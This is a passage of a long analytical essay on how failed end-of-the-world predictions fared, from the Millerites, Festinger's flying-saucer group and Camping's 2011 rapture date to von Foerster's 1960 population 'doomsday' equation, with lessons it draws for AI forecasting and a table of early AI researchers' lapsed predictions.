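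When that year ended, his followers recalculated. There is no year 0 between 1 BC and AD 1, so 2,300 years from 457 BC end in 1844, not 1843. A preacher named Samuel Snow then argued from the Jewish festivals that Christ would return on the Day of Atonement, which he placed on 22 October 1844. The correction was sound, but most Millerites adopted it only when they needed a later date. The new date was also more exact, a single day instead of a year.

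J. Gordon Melton's *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985) examines how religious groups cope with lapsed dates. Melton puts the number of Millerites at about 50,000 and describes what they did next. Some left. In Port Gibson, New York, a group had waited in a barn owned by a believer, Hiram Edson, and several went home at dawn on 23 October. Others set new dates, including one in 1854, and each drew fewer believers than the last. Miller confessed his error but still expected Christ's return until he died in 1849.

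Edson arrived at another explanation while walking to comfort his neighbours. Millerites had expected Christ, as high priest, to leave a heavenly temple and come down to earth. Edson concluded from the Letter to the Hebrews that on 22 October Christ had instead moved into the temple's innermost room, where he still had work to do. This kept Miller's date and arithmetic but replaced the predicted event with one that nobody on earth could check.

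Melton writes that most Millerites gradually embraced Edson's reading. That is doubtful, because the Seventh-day Adventists, who made it a doctrine, had only about 3,500 members when they organised as a church in 1863. The church now has millions of members, but nearly all of those who joined after 1863 had never expected anything to happen in 1844.

### Jehovah's Witnesses: 1914 and 1975

Charles Taze Russell founded the movement that became the Jehovah's Witnesses when he began publishing *Zion's Watch Tower* in 1879, as Abrahams relates in *The Pain of the Millennium*. Russell taught that Christ had already returned invisibly in 1874 and that human governments would fall in 1914. He arrived at 1914 by counting 2,520 years from the destruction of Jerusalem, which he placed in 606 BC.

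War broke out across Europe in 1914, which impressed believers, but human government survived. Russell's successors taught that Christ had begun to reign in heaven that year, and they later moved his invisible return from 1874 to 1914. When the Witnesses noticed the missing year 0, which had also caused an error in Miller's calculation, they redated the destruction of Jerusalem to 607 BC so that the sum would still give 1914. Medieval chronologers had also changed the start of their count, but their change postponed the end.

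The movement's leaders next promoted 1925 as the year when Abraham, Isaac and Jacob would rise from the dead, and attendance fell sharply after that date passed. A later date, 1975, was another Anno Mundi 6000. In *1975 New Info*, a critic's collection of the movement's statements, Alan Feuerbacher traces the excitement about 1975 to a 1966 book from the Watch Tower Society, the Witnesses' publishing body. A table in the book showed 6,000 years of human history ending in 1975. The Society also printed warnings against being too specific about the date, which Feuerbacher sets beside passages that encouraged readers to look forward to it. A few of those passages said outright that 1975 would bring Armageddon.

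The Society's yearly reports record about 59,000 baptisms in 1966, nearly 298,000 in 1974 and only about 95,000 in 1978. The number of active preachers rose from 2.02 million in 1974 to 2.25 million in 1976, fell to 2.18 million in 1978 and passed its old peak in 1980. The Witnesses baptised more than 200,000 people during the two years of decline, so the number who left, stopped preaching or died was larger than the fall in the total.

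Richard Singelenberg studied the failed date's effect on Dutch Witnesses in a 1989 article, "It Separated the Wheat From the Chaff". According to the independent scholar Thomas Kelly, in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), Singelenberg found that the failure harmed efforts to win converts, as Joseph Zygmunt had found for the movement's earlier dates. An approaching date seems to have brought people in, and its failure made recruiting harder for some years. The failure did not destroy the movement, which already had two million members, weekly meetings and many other beliefs.

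In *How Prophecy Succeeds* (2010), the scholar of religion George Chryssides objects to testing the Witnesses in this way. He argues that the Society does not regard prophecy as prediction that can fail. That may describe the leaders' theology correctly, and it helps explain how they kept their authority while changing their chronology several times. But the baptism figures suggest that many ordinary people treated 1975 as a prediction.

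### Festinger's flying-saucer study

The common belief that failure makes believers more fervent comes mainly from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They reasoned that after the date passes, a believer's faith in the prophecy conflicts with the knowledge that nothing happened. Festinger called the resulting discomfort cognitive dissonance. A believer who has given up too much to abandon the prophecy can ease the discomfort by winning converts, because a belief seems more likely to be true when more people share it.

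The three psychologists expected this only under the conditions listed in *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997). The believers must be deeply convinced and must have acted on the belief in ways that are hard to undo. The prediction must be specific enough to fail clearly, and its failure must be undeniable. The believers must also have one another's support.

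They chose a group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife in the suburbs of Chicago. She practised automatic writing, in which a spirit or other being supposedly moves the writer's hand, and believed that her messages came from extraterrestrials. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would carry her followers to safety beforehand. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a physician at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian, who held meetings at their home in East Lansing.

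The researchers heard of Martin through a newspaper. They and several paid observers joined the group by pretending to be believers, and some of them were in her house on the night of 20 December. Martin sent everyone out to the yard several times to meet saucers that did not come. Early the next morning she wrote down a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. Believers who had been turning reporters away now telephoned the newspapers with the news. *When Prophecy Fails* concludes that the committed members kept their faith and began to recruit with an energy they had never shown before.

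### What Kelly found in the archive

Kelly worked through Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan, including a box that archivists had recently unsealed. He argues that every major claim in the book is false.

The theory depends on a sharp rise in recruitment after the failure, and *When Prophecy Fails* describes very little recruitment beforehand. Kelly shows that the group had been trying to win people over for months. Martin's messages in April 1954 included instructions to spread the news. Charles Laughead sent announcements to editors in August and again later. *When Prophecy Fails* says that none of the recipients published the first one, but Kelly found it in the September issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*, with a promise of a book of Martin's teachings. The researchers' notes describe Laughead and others working hard to convince five teenage boys that they were among the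 144,000 who would be saved.

Some of this evidence is less damaging than Kelly suggests. He quotes notes of 18 and 19 December about enthusiasm for publicity and about organising members to receive callers, but the saucers had already failed to arrive on a first predicted date, so Festinger could have counted that activity as a response to disappointment. That explanation does not work for the messages of April or the letters of the summer and autumn.

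The most serious finding is that Riecken, one of the researchers, may have prompted the believers' recovery himself, in which case the study would have little value as evidence of how believers recover from a lapsed date. Martin's followers took him for someone of high spiritual rank and called him Brother Henry, and Martin told him he was "the favorite son of the Most God". On the night of the failure he pressed members to admit that the prophecy had failed, mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him. When Riecken said he was losing his faith and asked for help, Laughead gave a long speech that included the line "I can't afford to doubt." The psychologists later used this speech as evidence for their theory. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Festinger noted that Martin "brightened up fantastically" and started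 writing. She wrote the message that God had spared the world.

Other observers interfered too. One, Elizabeth Williams, told the Laugheads she had dreamed that a luminous man rescued her from a flood, and Martin took the story as independent confirmation. Williams also faked automatic writing for a member she disliked.

Kelly's evidence for what happened afterwards is mixed. The group broke up within weeks. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a flying-saucer magazine that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted". Within two years she told an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know the hour. She later taught under the name Sister Thedra, and followers collected her teachings in 24 volumes, which contain no defence of the prediction or the message that replaced it.

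Kelly describes all this as the collapse of a belief, but Laughead's remark is a reinterpretation, much like Edson's, and in hers Martin only gives up setting dates. Martin and the Laugheads still believed in extraterrestrial contact and travelled to Latin America together to pursue it. Kelly replies that only belief in the specific prophecy should count, since Festinger and his colleagues did not require the Millerites to give up Christianity. By that standard he is right that the belief died, though people can abandon a date and keep the outlook that produced it.

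The group may also have broken up for reasons other than the failed date. Martin fled the Chicago area under threat of being committed to a mental hospital, and the Laugheads were fighting to keep their children. Kelly himself cites a historian who found that local flying-saucer groups of the period often lasted only a few months, even without a failed prophecy.

Kelly has two strong pieces of evidence of dishonesty. According to the book, a believer named Mark held a box of Martin's sealed prophecies and was afraid to open it, which the authors presented as a sign of enduring faith. But the notes show that Riecken had given the box to one of the paid observers. The book also reports that only eight of the 33 people who attended meetings in East Lansing were heavily committed. Yet a year later, in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance*, Festinger wrote that Martin's group of 25 to 30 people had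 "believed completely" in her messages. Careless note-taking seems unlikely to explain either case.

Scholarly replies have been few so far. The Debrief's news report *Alarm Bells Went Off*, as quoted in the blog post *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud* (2025), grants that Kelly has exposed many ethical breaches but adds that not everyone thinks he has overturned the study. One possible defence predates Kelly's paper. In *Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009), Jon Stone complained that scholars had reduced Festinger's work to a single test, whether believers try to convert others after a failure. If the theory's main claim is that people explain failures away, Martin's case still fits it for at least a few days. The theory of cognitive dissonance also rests on many laboratory experiments that have nothing to do with prophecy. But the popular claim that failure turns believers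 into missionaries has lost its main example.

### How often groups survive, and whether they recruit

Later researchers doubted the claim about recruiting long before anyone opened the archive. Jane Allyn Hardyck and Marcia Braden studied a Pentecostal group who expected a nuclear war and built shelters fifty miles from a city. On 4 July, 135 of them went underground for 42 days. When they came out, their leader asked whether they had had victory, and they shouted that they had. They reread their recorded prophecies, decided that none had promised an immediate attack, and concluded that God had been testing them and using them to warn the world. Reporters watched throughout, giving the group a ready audience, but Hardyck and Braden saw no increase in attempts to convert anyone. Kelly counts this as a case in which conviction did not last, though by Melton's account members testified that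 their faith had grown.

Balch and his colleagues followed a group for the longest time. Between 1980 and 1996 they did four participant-observation studies of a small Baha'i sect in Montana whose leader, a chiropractor named Leland Jensen, predicted nuclear war for 29 April 1980. Members built shelters, distributed thousands of leaflets and wrote to the local newspaper. Balch and two students spent the night of the 29th in the shelters with them. The group met all the conditions under which Festinger's theory predicts more recruiting, but it stopped recruiting altogether. At the first meeting afterwards, Jensen brought a large box of books and urged his followers to go out and teach, but nobody took any of the books.

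Nobody left for six months. Those who eventually did usually gave doctrinal or personal reasons, although the branches in Wyoming and Arkansas had disbanded. Jensen and his deputy, Neal Chase, set more dates, for a total of twenty by 1995. Balch and colleagues recorded seven kinds of explanation for the failures, including miscalculation, a reprieve from God, a test of faith and fulfilment on a spiritual plane. After a comet failed to hit the earth in 1986, Jensen said that a "spiritual stone" had struck it instead.

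The leaders and the members responded to the predictions in increasingly different ways. Jensen and Chase issued confident press releases before each date and gave eager interviews after it, more or less as Festinger would have expected. Ordinary members prepared less for each new date and were less disappointed when it failed. Before the comet's date they were already saying that Jensen was only a man and might be mistaken, or that God might be testing them again. By 1996 the researchers found only one member who still put much weight on the dates. A former officer of the sect said people had become "desensitized" and would be shocked if a prediction came true. Members still believed in Jensen's mission, but they now spent their time on committees, a choir and a public-access television programme.

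Melton argued in 1985 that prophecy "seldom fails" inside a religious group, because believers reinterpret the event and then repair the group's morale. For example, the Universal Link, a worldwide network of spiritualists, expected a nuclear revelation by Christmas 1967. When none came, its members announced that a great release of cosmic energy had begun. Melton thought such tests usually strengthen a group. Kelly re-examined five groups that Melton had cited as survivors. Two had broken up immediately, a third had lost many members, and nobody can verify what became of a fourth. In a companion article, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, Kelly (2025) argues that a failed prophecy usually ends the group. Scholars missed this, he says, because surviving groups are much easier to find and study than dissolved ones. He adds that groups that take their dates from a widely accepted authority, such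 as the Bible, do better afterwards than those that rely on a leader's private revelations.

Kelly's point about survivors is convincing and applies to the Adventists and the Witnesses, who are famous because they survived. One way to avoid this bias is to look only at groups that researchers had joined or were following before the date. Martin's group dissolved, the Pentecostals were still together when the study ended, and the Montana sect shrank but was still meeting sixteen years later. Three cases are too few to give a survival rate, and press attention may have led researchers to unusual groups. The evidence on recruiting is more consistent. Apart from Martin's disputed case and the two leaders in Montana, these studies found that recruiting stayed the same or fell.

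### Money on 21 May 2011

Field researchers can see what believers do, but people may go along with a group without believing everything it teaches. In *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) tried to measure belief itself. They studied followers of Harold Camping, who predicted that Christ would take the saved to heaven, an event called the Rapture, on 21 May 2011, and that everyone else would suffer for five months until God destroyed the world on 21 October. Camping's radio network, Family Radio, had spent tens of millions of dollars announcing the May date.

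Camping's calculation resembled the medieval ones. He dated Noah's flood to 4990 BC, read God's warning that rain would come in seven days as meaning seven thousand years, and arrived at 2011. He had promoted September 1994 in an earlier book without claiming certainty, but he said there was no longer any question about the 2011 date.

If Camping was right, money would be worthless after 21 May. In the two weeks before that date, the economists asked people leaving his Bible study in Alameda, California, to choose between $5 immediately and a larger sum in four weeks. They offered the same choice to a comparison group from a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco, whose members also expected Christ's return but rejected attempts to predict the date.

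Each participant received a sheet of amounts from $1 to $500 and circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 today. Coin tosses then decided whether the choice would count. If it did, a researcher drew one of the amounts from a bag. A participant who had circled that amount received a cheque for it dated four weeks ahead, and anyone else received a cheque for $5 straight away. The circles had no effect on which amount was drawn, so nobody could gain by answering falsely. The smallest amount a person circled was therefore the least they would take after the predicted date instead of $5 today.

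| | Camping's followers | Seventh-day Adventists |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 23 | 29 |
| Median of the smallest amount accepted | $500 | $7 |
| Mean of the smallest amount accepted | $487 | about $20 |

All but one of Camping's followers refused every amount on the sheet, and the economists recorded these answers as $500. The exception would have accepted $200. The median Adventist treated $7 in four weeks as equal to $5 now, which gives a rough measure of ordinary impatience. A follower of Camping who was equally patient and refused even $500 must have thought the chance of the world carrying on was at most 7 in 500, or 1.4 percent, which implies at least 98.6 percent belief in the prophecy.

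The economists also varied the odds that a choice would count, from 6 percent for some participants to 50 percent for others. They suspected that people partly choose their religious beliefs, because faith may earn them heaven, and that fewer would choose to believe if believing cost them more. The odds made no visible difference, but the test had so few participants that it could have missed any effect that wasn't large.

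The stakes were also small. A person who circled every amount from $5 upwards could expect about $79 if the choice counted. A believer in the 50 percent group was giving up an average of about $37, and one in the 6 percent group less than $5. Some people might refuse that much to avoid an act that felt disloyal to God. About half of those approached declined to take part after reading the consent form, and some of the strictest believers stayed out because the exercise looked like gambling or like work on the sabbath. Even so, most of the participants meant what they said, since they chose in private and the gap between $7 and $500 is too wide to dismiss.

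After 21 May the economists could no longer reach the participants, so they read 1,538 posts on a public message board for believers, from the month before the date and the month after. Two hours after the predicted start, the board's moderator posted a 6,600-word essay suggesting that the Rapture would come at midnight in Jerusalem, and eight more posts endorsed the idea. When midnight passed, someone pointed out that the theory had ignored daylight saving time, which left another hour. Believers kept proposing new times, mostly within a day, until Camping announced on 23 May that a spiritual judgment had taken place. They had started recalculating before he said anything, which suggests that the demand for new dates doesn't come only from prophets. Camping kept 21 October as the end of the world. After that date passed too, he admitted that he had misinterpreted the signs, according to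 the news site IBTimes UK.

### The viral rapture date of 2025

A more recent prediction spread without a church or a radio network. Joshua Mhlakela, a South African preacher, said Jesus had told him in 2018 that he would come for his church on 23 and 24 September 2025. The Public Domain Review's *The End of the World as We (Didn’t) Know It* (2025) recounts how the claim became a trend on TikTok. ChurchLeaders' *Pastor Who Gave New Rapture Dates Is ‘One of the Biggest Scumbags of 2025’* (2025) reports that after those dates passed, Mhlakela told followers to add 13 days to allow for the older Julian calendar, which gave 6 and 7 October.

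A year later Mhlakela named 12 and 13 October 2026. Chris Melore (2026), in *Pastor who sparked doomsday panic claims the Rapture is just DAYS away*, reports that he called this his final date and said the earlier ones had not been errors, because God was giving people more time to repent. That date has now passed too. Melore also writes that scores of believers sold homes and cars or left their jobs in 2025. Nobody has yet studied Mhlakela's followers as Augenblick and colleagues studied Camping's, so it is hard to say how many of the people who shared the videos believed them.

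### What carries over to AI forecasters

The $5 cheques were good evidence that Camping's followers were sincere, but no evidence that they were right. The same applies to people who make sacrifices over AI. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is a reason to think he meant his warning about the end of the decade, and to reject the claim that such warnings are only marketing. It has no bearing on whether AI will be that dangerous by then.

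Economists would learn less by offering AI forecasters the same choice, because few of them are close to certain. A forecaster who was as patient as the Adventists and saw a 10 percent chance of extinction before the payment date would ask for about $7.80 instead of $7. Ordinary differences in patience would obscure a gap that small.

The social setting of these movements only partly resembles that of AI forecasting. Most of the groups researchers observed were small, and their members had chosen to join, met constantly and stood to lose friends if they left. AI forecasters include employees of rival companies, academics and professional forecasters, and many disagree in public. Some belong to close circles of friends and colleagues, where a lapsed date might be easier to excuse. But a looser network does not prevent misplaced certainty. Augenblick and colleagues found remarkably little social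 cohesion among Camping's followers, who were almost completely certain of his prediction.

Chase softened the failure of his later dates in advance by hedging. Before one of his dates for the bombing of New York, he said he did not really care whether it came "today, tomorrow, or next year". No outcome could have counted against that statement. The probabilities that AI forecasters publish also soften a failure in advance, but others can score a forecast such as a 20 percent chance of reaching a milestone by the end of 2027.

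In Montana, Chase kept setting dates long after his followers had stopped preparing for them. This split between leaders and members may be the most useful finding for anyone who wants AI warnings to be heard. A public that has seen several dated AI forecasts fail could also stop listening, even if the next forecast rests on much better evidence.

An AI forecast can come partly true, unlike a prophecy of the Rapture. A forecaster who expects AI to automate most programming in one year and most research in the next might be right only about programming, and would deserve some credit. But partial credit is easy to abuse. Chase predicted that a nuclear bomb would destroy New York on 29 November 1992. When terrorists set off a conventional bomb at the World Trade Center three months later, he found a verse in Daniel about "a season and a time", took a season to be three months and counted the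 prediction as a success. By October 1994, after several more failures, he was claiming "a 100 percent track record". Forecasters who want credit for being partly right need to say before the date which lesser events would count.

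## A scientific end-date: the population equation that pointed to 13 November 2026

An end-date taken from a curve comes with many smaller predictions, because the curve also gives a figure for every earlier year. The best-known example is *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), published in *Science* that November. It fitted an equation to 24 estimates of the world's past population, and the equation gave an infinite population late in 2026. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois who specialized in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Time magazine reported that he foretold extinction "not as a mystic does" but with "earnest and scholarly equations".

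The paper's full title gave the day as Friday 13 November 2026, which has now passed. The world has about 8.3 billion people, and demographers in dozens of countries worry about too few births (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*).

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

In exponential growth, a population increases by the same percentage every year, so every doubling takes equally long and the population is finite at every date. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises in proportion to the population. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the second takes 50, the third 25, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into the first 200 years, so the curve reaches infinity at a definite date.

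Exponential growth is dN/dt = aN, where N is the population, t is time and a is a constant growth rate. Von Foerster and colleagues let the growth rate increase with N. In the simplest case the rate is a₀N, which gives dN/dt = a₀N². Then 1/N falls by a₀ every year, so it reaches zero at some date t₀, when N becomes infinite. The solution is N = K/(t₀ − t), where K is 1/a₀, so each doubling takes half of the time left before t₀.

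World population growth looked much more like the second kind than the first. According to Hart's *News just in* (2026), the population took more than 300 years to double from half a billion to one billion, which it reached in 1805. The next doubling took 121 years, and the one after that took 48, ending in 1974.

Biologists had reason to expect population growth to slow. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply quickly at first, then crowd one another and level off along an S-shaped curve called the logistic. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people differ from flies because they can communicate and form coalitions. Larger coalitions, they reasoned, are better at overcoming natural hazards, so growth per head should rise with population. The failure of earlier logistic forecasts supported their argument. The biologist Raymond Pearl and others had used logistic curves to predict one population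 ceiling after another, and according to *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*, the world passed every one without pause.

### The fit and the break

Von Foerster and colleagues let the data choose the exponent, which came out very close to 1:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

For 1960, the time left is 66.87 years. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives 2.79 billion people. The table compares this and three later results with the real populations.

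| Year | Years left until 2026.87 | Population by the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66.87 | 2.79 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1974 | 52.87 | 3.52 billion | 4.0 billion |
| 2000 | 26.87 | 6.88 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 6.87 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |

The equation differed from the 24 historical population estimates by about 7 percent on average, which is good for figures that go back to the time of Christ. With the equation and the evidence of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, according to the paper. The chronologers' estimates of the date of Anno Mundi 6000 did not converge in this way as it approached.

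The paper also runs the equation backwards for fun and calculates that the first human being would have lived about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The equation clearly fails at some point in the past, and the fit could not show when it would fail in the future.

Accounts differ on when the world's population stopped following the formula. The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), says that the predictions were remarkably accurate until about 1993. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) puts the start of the break only a few years after the formula was published. The dates differ because MacEachern is describing the total population and the 2012 paper is describing its growth. Between 1960 and 1974 the population grew by about 2.1 percent a year, faster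 than the 1.7 percent the formula implied. Between 1974 and 2000 it grew by about 1.7 percent a year, when the formula implied 2.6. But by 1974 the population was so far ahead of the formula that the formula took almost twenty years to catch up.

People who checked only the population totals in those years gained confidence in the equation. Umpleby's 1987 note in *Science*, listed in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*, was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the same in 1994, the halfway point. But by then the growth rate had been falling for a quarter of a century. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that it peaked in the 1960s, just as the equation was published.

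Growth slowed because people had fewer children. Women had five children on average in 1960 and now have 2.2, and births have fallen from 32 a year per thousand people to 16. This is part of what demographers call the demographic transition. As a country grows richer and healthier, its death rate falls first, which speeds up population growth, and its birth rate falls later, which slows it down. Von Foerster and colleagues had assumed that better living conditions would always mean faster growth, which was true only until prosperous parents began choosing smaller families. At the formula's pace, the population would have doubled from 4 to 8 billion in about 23 years, but it took 48, the same as the previous doubling.

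### What was serious and what was a joke

Von Foerster's birthday was 13 November. "It was a joke," the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026). The fitted value of 2026.87 does fall in mid-November, but the paper gives it an error of 5.5 years either way, which is too large to identify a month.

Even that margin was much too narrow. It measured only how precisely the 24 estimates fixed the date, assuming that the population would stay on the curve, which it did not.

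The authors did not expect the population to become infinite. Their subtitle makes the prediction conditional on growth continuing as it had over the previous two thousand years, and in 1962 they published a reply in *Science* about the difference between projections and forecasts. But they were serious in claiming that technology would keep feeding people, so that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but "be squeezed to death". They were also serious that societies needed a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. In 1960, they wrote, that meant halving the birth rate and cutting the average family to just over two children.

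Births have since fallen by almost exactly that much. Cohen says that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That is true of the equation, but the paper's last page is about having fewer children. Von Foerster and his co-authors thought this would be extraordinarily difficult to bring about, and the measures they listed were laws and heavy taxes on large families. Some governments used coercion, but in most of the world the birth rate fell without it.

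*Science* marked the anniversary with a retrospective by the economist Javier Birchenall, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*. According to Luis Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Birchenall credits the original paper with a new kind of model and early successes, and records its eventual failure. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, objects that Birchenall treats a tongue-in-cheek argument as a forecast. In Rocha's reading, von Foerster wanted to show that past data cannot predict a system that regulates itself. The original paper only partly supports this reading. It calls for a control on population but doesn't predict that one will appear, and it states that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years".

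The qualifications soon disappeared from public accounts. *'Doomsday'* (1966), a news agency report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, quotes a scientist named Robert White-Stevens as saying there would be "standing room only" on 13 November 2026. He kept the condition that present trends continue, but the report gives no margin of error and no hint of a joke. White-Stevens expected 50 billion people, or 10,000 per square mile of land. The correct density, using the land area in the 1960 paper, is about 950 per square mile.

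Improbable Research's *Doomsday* (2026) suggests that von Foerster and his two co-authors might have shared the 2011 Ig Nobel Prize for mathematics, a comic award whose winners included Harold Camping and Dorothy Martin, if their date had been earlier. But their prediction could be tested before its date, while Martin's followers could test hers only by waiting for the saucers. Census figures showed by about 2000 that the population had left von Foerster's curve, so his prediction had failed a quarter of a century before the end-date.

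### Later dates from the same curve

Other scientists have refitted the curve and obtained new dates. *Hominid evolution* (2010) moved the point of infinity to about 2040. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, got 2030. He also concluded that growth had been hyperbolic only since about 1700, when it sped up sharply, and not for the whole two thousand years, as von Foerster and colleagues had thought. He links the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

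Not everyone who refitted the equation was defending the original prediction, though the refits look like recalculation. Yakovenko accepts that the data depart from the curve after 2000, and predicts a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030 instead of an infinite population. The United Nations already puts the population at about that number, though Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower. Hart cites an estimate that the population will keep growing to about 10.3 billion late in this century. *Footprints to singularity*, an earlier model, also predicted an end to growth but was wrong about when. It put the peak at 7.2 to 7.6 billion between 2018 and 2023, but the population passed 8 billion in 2022.

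### The same kind of curve in world output

Some economic arguments about AI begin with a similar curve. *A Compact Mathematical Model* reports that world output from AD 1 to 1973 fits a steeper hyperbola than population does, rising in proportion to the square of 1/(t₀ − t). We would expect this if population and output per person were both growing hyperbolically.

The best-known version is David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Roodman used estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, going back to 10,000 BC. In his model, the growth rate depends on the level of output, and random shocks push it up or down, so the model produces a range of futures instead of a single line. Most of the historical figures fall near the middle of the range the model would have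 predicted for them. When the model is run forward, output almost certainly becomes infinite, with a median date of 2047.

Roodman doesn't believe that output can become infinite. He takes the result as a sign that the human economy is unstable, and thinks that if the old pattern returns, AI is the most plausible cause. He also allows for collapse, and writes in the closing lines of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that "the range of possible futures is wide".

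His colleague Tom Davidson used a milestone that could actually happen. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) defines explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the recent rate and fast enough to double output in under three years. In his critique of Roodman's model, *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson reports that the model gives a 50 percent chance of growth at that rate by 2043.

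The obvious objection is that growth stopped accelerating long ago, and output per person in the richest economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for about 150 years. Davidson explains both the earlier acceleration and the later steady growth with a loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. Growth can keep accelerating while all three links hold. The demographic transition broke the third, because higher output no longer led people to have more children. New ideas also become harder to find, so even steady growth requires a growing number of researchers.

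The same break ruined von Foerster's equation. Hyperbolic growth had held for nearly three centuries on Yakovenko's dating, and it ended within about a decade when parents changed their behaviour. The number of children per woman would have given a warning that a longer run of population totals would not, because it measured the mechanism behind the growth. Roodman's 2047 forecast has the same weakness as von Foerster's 5.5-year margin of error. Its model includes random shocks, but it still assumes that the process behind past growth will continue.

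### Whether AI could close the loop again

The reply is that AI could turn economic growth into more research without more people. Alexander's *1960* (2019) argues that the demographic slowdown cancelled the explosion von Foerster had projected, because societies could no longer turn growth into more people and so into more researchers. If AI can do research, a company that earns more can buy more computers to run more AI systems, whose ideas can raise output further. This loop would not depend on how many children people want.

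The failure of von Foerster's prediction doesn't refute this argument, because the argument doesn't require the old trend to have continued. It does assume that AI takes over enough of the work. If some necessary part still depended on people, such as building factories or running slow experiments, that part would limit the whole process.

Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, derive such a condition for humanoid robots that help to build more robots. They divide the rate at which each robot's work adds new robots by the rate at which robots wear out. If a tenth of the robots wear out each year and each robot's work adds 0.05 of a new one, the ratio is 0.5 and the robots cannot replace themselves. If each adds 0.2, the ratio is 2 and the stock grows on its own. When each robot also becomes more productive as the stock grows, the equations can produce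 von Foerster's hyperbola.

Zaccone and colleagues say that their model is not a forecast. They found that varying their assumptions had little effect on the condition but greatly shifted the date at which robots would outnumber people. The same is probably true of explosive growth in general. If AI restarts the loop, the date of any explosion will depend on when it does so and how quickly AI systems can multiply. We can't infer either from the population of the Roman Empire or the output of medieval Europe. The history supports the claim that growth accelerates while the loop is closed, but it gives little support to the dates 2043 or 2047.

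Ben Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, groups AI forecasts with the 1970s computer models that predicted collapse from overpopulation. But he calls scenarios such as *AI 2027* "design documents, not forecasts", because they describe what companies with trillions of dollars are trying to build. Nobody was trying to make the world's population infinite, and its growth slowed through the separate decisions of hundreds of millions of families. In AI, a few companies and their investors can decide to stop a trend or to continue it for as long as money and computing power allow, so forecasters who extrapolate AI capabilities need to track spending as well as test scores.

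## Collections of public AI predictions whose dates have passed

Since the 1950s, AI researchers have been predicting machines as capable as people, and many of their dates have passed. Most of these dates came from the forecaster's own judgement rather than from an equation like von Foerster's. The forecasters volunteered them in lectures, articles and interviews, so they chose whether to make a prediction, which year to name and how precisely to describe the event.

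### Simon, Minsky and the first lapsed dates

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, wrote a lecture with four predictions for the next ten years. The blog Conversable Economist (2020) reprints them. The table adds the best-known later predictions by Simon and by Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field.

| Year | Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell: "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" | 1967 | Happened in 1997, 30 years late |
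| 1957 | Simon and Newell: a computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 1967 | 29 to 59 years late, depending on what counts as important |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell: a computer will write music that critics accept "as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | 1967 | Disputed |
| 1957 | Simon and Newell: most theories in psychology will be computer programs or statements about them | 1967 | Has not happened |
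| 1960 | Simon: machines will be capable of "doing any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Has not happened for all work |
| 1967 | Minsky: within a generation, the problem of creating AI "will be substantially solved" | 1990s | Not solved by then, disputed now |

The chess prediction came true when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It is harder to say when the theorem prediction came true. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about sixty years but was little known outside its field. If the theorem has to be famous, the prediction did not come true until 2026, with Navier–Stokes.

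In an exchange of emails about the chess prediction (Rapaport and Simon 1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. That assessment makes sense only if the ten-year limit was a minor detail.

Writers usually date Simon's line about "any work" to 1965, when it appeared in one of his books. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their original sources for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. He also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage says people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. But that remark does little to soften Simon's claim about what machines would be able to do, because people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better, as long as machines are further ahead in other jobs.

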